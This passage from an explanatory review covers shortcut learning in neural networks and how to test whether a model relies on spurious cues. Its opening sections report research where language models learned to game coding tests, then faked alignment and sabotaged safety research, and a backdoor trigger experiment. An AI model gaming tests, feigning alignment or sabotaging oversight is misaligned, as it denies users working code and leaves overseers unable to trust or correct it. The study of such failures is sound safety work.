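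On the coding task, every training answer was a cheat, yet the model became better at writing correct programs. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheats. When the training data contained no unwanted behaviour, inoculation did not significantly reduce performance on the tasks themselves, whereas LfF did on unbiased digits. However, fine-tuning on clean online posts with an inoculation prompt made a model worse at following other instructions.

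In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with GPT-4.1, a much larger model. They fine-tuned it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English, and often in capitals. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, they added the instruction only to the Spanish half, and the model learned to answer in French. That version needs a label for every example, much as group DRO does.

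A developer may not need to describe the behaviour exactly. Tan's team fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking and on unpopular tastes in art and music, and each caused some emergent misalignment. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced it in all three cases. In another experiment, a hidden trigger made the model misbehave. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" blocked it, so the developer didn't have to know what the trigger was.

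### Where inoculation is fragile

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. On the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues suggest testing instructions before training and choosing the one that brings out the most unwanted behaviour. Across the instructions they tried, the correlation between the amount of unwanted behaviour brought out before training and the later benefit was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the online posts, and 0.57 for both the maths task and a coding test on another model.

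The Qwen2 coding experiment doesn't fit this rule. None of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet they worked as inoculation. They may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the model's answers. Even so, the result weakens the evidence for the usual explanation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with emergent misalignment, where the instructions often failed to bring out either the narrow bad behaviour or the broader kind, possibly because the unmodified model refused. When the instructions don't bring out the behaviour, a developer can't use the rule to choose among them.

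Anthropic notes in its post on the method that more training can also weaken the effect. Wichers's team suspect that long training changes how the model interprets the instruction, so that the instruction no longer accounts for the behaviour.

A model trained with inoculation can still produce the unwanted behaviour when asked. When told to cheat, Qwen2.5 7B cheated more after inoculation than a model trained without it, and it also complied with more harmful requests. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about the security of the model's code could still trigger emergent misalignment, even though the prompt didn't ask for bad behaviour and hadn't appeared in training. Inoculation affects when the model uses the shortcut, but more prompts may trigger it than the developer intended.

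### Reward hacking in production training

Both teams fine-tuned models on finished answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. They trained models on coding environments from Anthropic's real training where cheating was possible. This setup is much closer to ordinary practice than restaurant reviews or Spanish in capitals, although the researchers made sure the models knew about the possible cheats.

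The models learned to cheat on their training tasks, and in other settings they began to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, this wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, but the models still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks.

So the prompt changed what the models generalised from the shortcut but didn't stop them from taking it. This doesn't help a customer who wants working code if the model still writes programs that only pass the tests, but the cheating no longer comes with sabotage. Tan's experiments on emergent misalignment had a similar outcome, since the inoculated models still wrote insecure code. In Wichers's experiments, however, the unwanted behaviour itself became rarer.

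One likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning uses fixed answers, so an instruction to cheat can't add more cheating to the data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers after reading the instruction, and permission to cheat makes it easier for the model to discover ways to cheat. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) avoided this by generating answers with one prompt and training on them with another. According to Anthropic's post, their version can reduce reward hacking itself.

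A cheating rate measured on training tasks, with permission to cheat still in the prompt, doesn't show how often the model would cheat on a user's ordinary request for a program. To find out whether inoculation weakens the shortcut, researchers would have to remove the permission and test the model on new problems that it could either solve or cheat on.

### Replications in 2026

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the central result outside Anthropic with Llama 3.3 70B. Jose and Stastny used 103 coding problems and changed the tests so that the expected answers were wrong. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected values directly. They scored misalignment by averaging ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the law.

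Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those that cheated under an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Because a correct program failed these tests, only cheating could earn the reward. The experiment could therefore show whether inoculation limits the resulting misalignment, but not whether it makes a model cheat less.

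Jose and Stastny report, however, that Golechha and colleagues (2026), who also built an open version of the Anthropic experiment, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. The environments and models differ between the experiments, and it is unclear which difference matters.

Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning, so that the later prompts wouldn't need to change. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favorably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. By most tests, it had adopted the belief that protects models when stated in the prompt.

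Training on the documents gave no protection. After reinforcement learning, the misalignment scores of these models ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A random split of the nine runs would separate the two groups this cleanly less than 1% of the time. The documents had already raised misalignment before any cheating, mostly on one measure, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that measure out. The models trained on the documents were also faster to learn to cheat.

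In another experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views did work, and the models that learned to cheat took on those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but struggle to replace an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. The inoculation failed even though what the model said about reward hacking suggested it would succeed.

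### Shortcuts in an agent's memory

Language model agents often keep a memory of past tasks, and this memory can mislead them without any further training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent heating food. The agent retrieves old records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave happens to be right. It may then go to the microwave whenever a record mentions one, whatever the task.

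A shortcut stored in an agent's memory can also reinforce itself. A wrong association in a conversation disappears when the conversation ends, but a stored one can return at any later step. If the agent acts on it, the record of that action also goes into memory and looks like further evidence for the association.

The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. These are some of the household-task results for Qwen3.6-27B. The last three columns show how often the model's reasoning followed a spurious pattern, so lower is better there.

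| | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

In the first two patterns, another factor influences both what the memory contains and which action is right. That factor may be recorded, like the type of task, or unrecorded, like a user's unstated preference. The third pattern arises because only certain events get stored. The memory system that was more accurate on ordinary tasks also led the model to follow spurious patterns more often. Both systems search for records associated with the current task, and a misleading record can match the task as well as a useful one.

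These rates show that agents will act on such patterns when memory contains them. The researchers built the datasets to trigger the problem, so the rates don't measure how common it is in normal use.

The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes the agent's memory but not the language model. It takes each record's numerical representation and subtracts the average for records written at the same step, which removes what they share because of the situation. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL ranks records lower if their match depends on features that vary mainly between steps. With Llama 4 and a memory system called G-Memory, CAMEL reduced reasoning from unrecorded common causes on the household tasks from 57.6% to 38.3%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. JTT, adapted for the same purpose, reached 41.7% and 86.4%.

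CAMEL needs no list of cues, but it assumes that whatever the records of one step have in common is irrelevant. In the household example, what they share includes the type of task, which also determines the right action. Subtracting the task type didn't reduce accuracy in these tests, perhaps because the agent could still read the task in its instructions. An agent that had to recover the situation from its memory might lose information it needs.

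## Evidence about the features themselves

Nearly all the evidence so far consists of accuracy scores, which can rise either because a network has learned better features or because it uses the same features differently. Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, because it depends on both how well the network recognises the core feature and how strongly the shortcut biases it towards the wrong answer.

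Suppose two models sort circles from triangles. Model A ignores colour but is poor at recognising shapes, so it is right 80% of the time whatever the colour. Model B is good at recognising shapes, but colour also influences it. Its shape scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a misleading colour subtracts 2. B is wrong when the result is below zero, which happens for 20% of pictures with a misleading colour.

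| | Misleading colour (worst group) | Same pictures in grey | Misleading colour, twice as vivid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 100% | 60% |

The two models have the same worst-group accuracy, but repainting the pictures affects only B. A new last layer that ignored colour could bring B's accuracy close to 100%, but no last layer can help A if its features lack the shape information it needs.

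### What t-SNE and SVCCA measure

Niu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their explorer learned different features. One is a t-SNE plot of the coloured digits. t-SNE turns each image's long list of features into a point on a page. It converts the distances between images into probabilities that two images are neighbours, *p* in the original features and *q* on the page, then moves the points to minimise

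sum over pairs of *p* · ln(*p*/*q*).

This sum grows quickly when true neighbours end up far apart but hardly at all when distant images end up close together. The plot is therefore fairly reliable for seeing which images are near neighbours, but much less so for judging how far apart the clusters are. It can also change with the settings and the random starting positions.

In the standard network's plot, images of the same colour form one cluster, whichever digit they show. The explorer's plot separates the digits, with blurrier borders, and colour matters less. The plots agree with the accuracy scores, but they leave out the last layer, which determines how much each feature affects the classification. If colour changes one feature by 10 units and shape changes another by 1, images of the same colour will be neighbours and the plot will show colour clusters. The network will still classify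 by shape alone if the last layer gives the colour feature a weight of zero.

SVCCA, the similarity measure, compares two layers on the same images. It keeps the directions in which each layer's activity varies most, finds combinations of them that correlate as strongly as possible between the two layers, and averages the correlations. The score is close to 1 if one layer is a rotated or stretched copy of the other, but it can be low if one layer stores the same information in a more complicated form.

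A low score therefore shows that two networks differ but doesn't show that either is more robust. Niu's team found that pushing the features of two networks apart during training did not make it easier to learn a rule other than the shortcut. They suggest that differences in function may matter more than distances between features. The same caution applies to their SVCCA results.

As a control, the comparison included two standard networks. Their corresponding layers were similar on the digits, so different random starting weights can't explain why the explorer looked so different. But the explorer had also trained on altered images, and random alterations might have lowered the similarity too. The comparison also used the version of the digits with 5% exceptions, where roadblocks improved accuracy least.

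High similarity can also be misleading. If two layers share 99 of 100 directions exactly and the remaining one is unrelated, the average correlation is 0.99, even though the unrelated direction could be the one that encodes shape.

### What heat maps can miss

The remaining evidence comes from Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a late convolutional layer into a heat map. It gives more weight to maps that would raise the predicted class's score if they were stronger. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM shows only which parts of an image a network uses. The heat map can't separate a digit's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. For the mountain climber, a heat map centred on the person doesn't show whether the network uses the climber's posture, rope or jacket.

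A heat map should at least depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. For the model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, a gradient-based explanation is the pair of weights, so it has to change. Another check is to train the network on shuffled labels and see whether the map changes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps don't depend on the weights or the training data. Guided Grad-CAM is essentially an edge detector, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Maps from ordinary Grad-CAM, which Niu's team used, do change when the weights are random. The textbook treats this as a minimum requirement, so passing the check doesn't show that a map is right.

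Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For some networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They checked which networks relied on the cue by adding it to new images. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class paired with it in training, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

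The table shows how closely heat maps of images with a tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The heat maps come from the simplest of the four methods tested, which uses plain gradients. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to zero.

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
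| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps picked out the tag almost as well when the network ignored it as when the network used it. On the dog photographs, they did slightly better when the network ignored it. A bright region is therefore weak evidence that a network uses that part of the image. The study didn't include Grad-CAM, which may perform differently.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. Participants without the warning gave a network that relied on a cue a median rating of 3 when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 when they saw none. Warned participants who saw heat maps gave it a median of 3, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement on no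 explanation. Only TCAV, which measures the influence of a concept that the user names, lowered the median to 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some explanations can reveal unknown cues. Researchers have also used explanations to find real shortcuts. Delzer and Bender cite a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Such a tag is small but visible, and plainly irrelevant once someone sees it. In Adebayo's tests, however, blurred backgrounds were much harder to detect, even for an examiner who knew about them.

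The climbing pictures are a favourable case for Grad-CAM because readers already know the mountain is the suspected cue. If the explorer had switched to a cue nobody suspected, its heat maps could easily have looked reasonable.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits only the last layer on balanced data, can also test what a network's features contain. If the refitted layer does well on the rare groups, the earlier layers must already have represented the core feature.

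*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports these worst-group accuracies:

| | Standard training | With a new last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On three of the four datasets, the new last layer did about as well as training the whole network with group labels. Training that layer requires balanced images with group labels, which came from the validation sets. Since the earlier layers stayed the same, a t-SNE plot or an SVCCA comparison of those layers would show no change, despite the 18-point gain on Waterbirds.

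The same researchers also trained networks on different versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the birds against plain grey. These are again worst-group accuracies:

| Backgrounds in training | Tested on ordinary backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match the bird in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always match the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

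The network trained without any exceptions recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained on grey backgrounds. All four networks started from ImageNet weights, so this ability may not have come from training on Waterbirds.

The network trained on grey backgrounds reached only 75.2% worst-group accuracy when the backgrounds returned, barely more than one trained on the biased pictures. Nothing in its training had required it to ignore backgrounds. Training on varied backgrounds did, and raised worst-group accuracy to 91.9%. This matters for roadblocks because removing every background is roughly what a perfect editor would do. An explorer trained on images without the cue could have the same problem, although the roadblock autoencoder changes photographs far less than removing the background does.

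### Do special training methods improve the features?

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses last-layer retraining to compare standard training with methods designed for worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, standard training scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. When the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, standard training scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. They repeated the comparison on CelebA, two text datasets, satellite images and chest X-rays. After retraining, none of the methods designed for worst-group accuracy beat standard training by more than 1 to 2 points on any dataset.

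So group DRO had mostly changed how the network used the core feature, not whether the feature was there. In further runs, retraining the last layer didn't improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests their last layers were already close to ideal. Retraining did help on the satellite images, but the validation and test images there were newer than the training images, so the new layer may have adapted to newer images.

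Other training choices can also improve a score without improving the features. One is weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tried, about 5 points below the best. After last-layer retraining, the same network had the highest worst-group accuracy.

Pretraining changed the features, and in some cases so did altering the training images. On the satellite images, blending pairs of training images reduced accuracy after retraining from 42% to 30%. On Waterbirds, blanking out random blocks of the training images also made the features worse. The researchers think the blocks covered the whole bird more often than the whole background, which made the network more likely to use the background.

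Roadblocks also alter the training images, so they could make the features better or worse. The comparison covered only methods that reweight examples or groups, leaving methods that produce diverse models to future work. Testing whether the explorer's features are better would require retraining its last layer and a standard network's last layer on the same balanced images. Niu's team don't report such a test, so their gains on photographs could come from new features or from better use of features the network had already learned from ImageNet.

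### When the core feature is missing

Last-layer retraining fails if the network never learned the core feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* finds one such case, using images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise below. The top digit always matched the label in training, and the network relied on it so completely that its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still use the lower half well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. When the top digit didn't match the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new layer could use even the photographs.

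A method that makes a network learn new features can therefore help most when the cue has no exceptions and the core feature is much harder to learn. BAR meets the first condition, but both networks started from ImageNet weights and so already had many features.

A failed test also doesn't prove that the network never learned the feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network can discard important information before its last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

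### A cue that becomes easier to find

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a network that has stopped using a cue often contains more information about it than one that still uses it.

Researchers fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference and fact checking, with and without methods for avoiding shortcuts. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to detect a shortcut cue from BERT's features. One such cue was overlap, where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Examples with overlap are often labeled "entailment".

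Compression measures how easily the probe could extract the cue. It is the number of bits needed to record the right answers without the probe, divided by the number needed with it. The MultiNLI overlap data had 18,542 training examples, half with the cue and half without, so recording the answers without a probe takes one bit each, or 18,542 bits. A compression of 3.2 reduces this to about 5,800 bits, and 4.9 reduces it to about 3,800.

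| Model, trained on MultiNLI | Compression for overlap | Accuracy when overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | not tested |
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% |

Debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that a biased model already gets right. Strengthening this effect made the overlap cue easier to extract. Overlap was easier to extract from all eight debiased models than from models with standard fine-tuning, and all eight were more accurate when overlap was misleading.

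The pattern has exceptions. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively correlated in the other (−0.26), though each correlation was based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, a similar inference dataset, two of the methods made overlap slightly harder to extract while still improving accuracy.

These results are evidence against the claim that a more robust model must have features free of the cue, but they don't show that the model is worse. A network may need to recognise overlap to handle it correctly, and its features can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Mendelson and Belinkov agree that it isn't necessarily bad for a cue to be easier to extract.

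*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports that gender became harder to extract from many networks during standard training on CelebA, although such networks usually rely heavily on gender to predict hair colour. How easily a probe can extract a cue is therefore a poor measure of how much the network uses it.

Information about the shortcut cue that remains in a network's features can do harm later if someone fits a new last layer to biased data. A network whose features lacked the cue would not have this weakness. CLIP lost effective robustness when researchers fitted a new last layer on ImageNet, even though its features stayed the same.

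### Shape, texture and robustness

Research on texture shows how easy it is to treat a measure of what a network uses as a measure of its robustness. In 2018, Geirhos, Rubisch and other researchers tested people and networks on pictures with conflicting texture and shape, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People usually classified the pictures by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually classified them by texture. Shape bias is the share of these pictures that a model classifies by shape.

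The researchers then made Stylized ImageNet by using style transfer to replace the original textures, so that texture no longer reveals the class. Training on it raised shape bias, and training on a mixture of stylised and ordinary pictures made networks more robust to corruptions such as noise. The paper's title states that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". But the stylised pictures also made the training data more varied, which could have improved robustness by itself.

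*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports results for several ResNet-50s that help distinguish between the two explanations. ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted images.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
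| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet, then a new last layer on Stylized ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |

The network trained only on stylised pictures had by far the highest shape bias, but it did slightly worse on corrupted pictures (ImageNet-C) than the ordinary network. Training on both stylised pictures and ImageNet, then on ImageNet again, left shape bias at its original level but improved accuracy on every test. Training on both sets without that last step gave almost the same shape bias as fitting a new last layer to stylised pictures, but the two networks' accuracy on corrupted pictures differed by 9 points. Shape bias alone can't explain these results, and more varied training pictures seem a better explanation for the gains on ImageNet-C.

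The original claim has some support. The network trained only on stylised pictures lost almost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, so its scores on the other two tests are good for its accuracy level. Five networks are also too few to establish what causes robustness in general.

Shape bias depends partly on a network's last layer. A new last layer raised it from 21.4% to 34.0% without changing the features. That is still far below the 81.4% that full training on stylised pictures reached, so full training probably changed the features as well. The network trained on both sets and then on ImageNet again did better than an ordinary one when adapted to image segmentation, which suggests that it had learned better shape features despite its low shape bias.

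### Editing the cue

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a cue is to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. This measures the cue's effect on the answer, which a heat map or a probe does not. Adebayo and colleagues used such edits to identify the networks that relied on their tags, stripes and blur. Repainting the circles and triangles tests models A and B in the same way.

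The choice of edit can affect the result. Researchers testing last-layer retraining used images with a digit above a photograph, and covered the digit with black to see whether the network could use the photograph. They warn that black isn't neutral, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty space looks more like a 1. Swapping the 0s and 1s would avoid this problem. An edit also has to leave the core feature unchanged, which is easy when editing a tag in the corner of an image but hard when editing a person's gender.

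### Changing the network instead of the image

Researchers can also remove a feature inside the network, which helps when they can't cleanly edit the cue in the image. When Ahsan and colleagues switched off the 1% of units most closely related to bandages, accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages more than doubled. Nothing else in the network changed, so it must have been using information in those units.

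Removal can be harder to interpret when it involves training. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) searched an already fine-tuned BERT for weights that could be set to zero to remove a shortcut. The best mask raised accuracy on HANS, where overlapping words mislead, from 62.0% to 68.7%, but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.4% to 81.9%. A mask found the same way but without the objective against shortcuts also raised HANS accuracy, to 64.2%, so about a third of the gain may have come from removing weights in general. The search took 12 passes over the training data, so it may have taught the network a new rule as well as removing the old one.

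The mask that worked best on HANS lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 75.6% on examples where negation words mislead. A mask made with a biased model that sees only the hypothesis raised accuracy on those examples slightly, to 79.0%, but reached only 64.3% on HANS. Meissner and colleagues present this difference as a benefit, because a user can switch between masks. The results also show that removing one shortcut can leave another in place or make it worse.

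Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, swapped a network's internal activity instead of deleting it. They trained a small transformer to read a list of coloured shapes, each linked to an item, and name the item that goes with a given colour. The network scored 100% on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. After further training, still with at most eight shapes but with pictures replacing some of the text, it scored 69.5% on the longer text lists.

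To find out why, they made pairs of inputs for which rules based on position in the list and on content would give different answers. They copied the network's activity from one input into its processing of the other and checked which rule the answer followed. In its final layer, the network trained only on text relied almost entirely on position. After training with pictures, it relied mainly on content.

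Buzeta and colleagues measured both what the network used and how well it did on unfamiliar data, which is better evidence of a changed rule than accuracy or an internal comparison alone. They also tested whether pictures had helped only by exposing the network to longer inputs. Adding meaningless filler to the text raised accuracy to 57.5%, so longer inputs explain some of the gain but not all of it. The method requires two rules that researchers can state in advance, which is easier for a synthetic task than for recognising a bird.

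### Cues that the designers don't know

Editing or removing a cue can only test cues that someone has already named. A method may pass such a test because its designers chose its settings with that cue in mind, and the network may now rely on a different cue. One safeguard is for a separate team to choose the cues and keep them secret until training and tuning are complete. The team can then edit each cue and compare the network's reactions with those of a standard network.

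Two of the earlier experiments come close to a blind test. Ravichander and colleagues gave the training method information about one planted cue but not the other, and found that reliance on the hidden cue usually increased. SpuriVerse tested models on types of cue missing from the fine-tuning data and found large gains, but also losses on ordinary questions. In both cases, the people who ran the training knew the test cues. Even a fully blind test covers only the cues the testers think of, so it would help to include cues found in natural data as well as planted ones.
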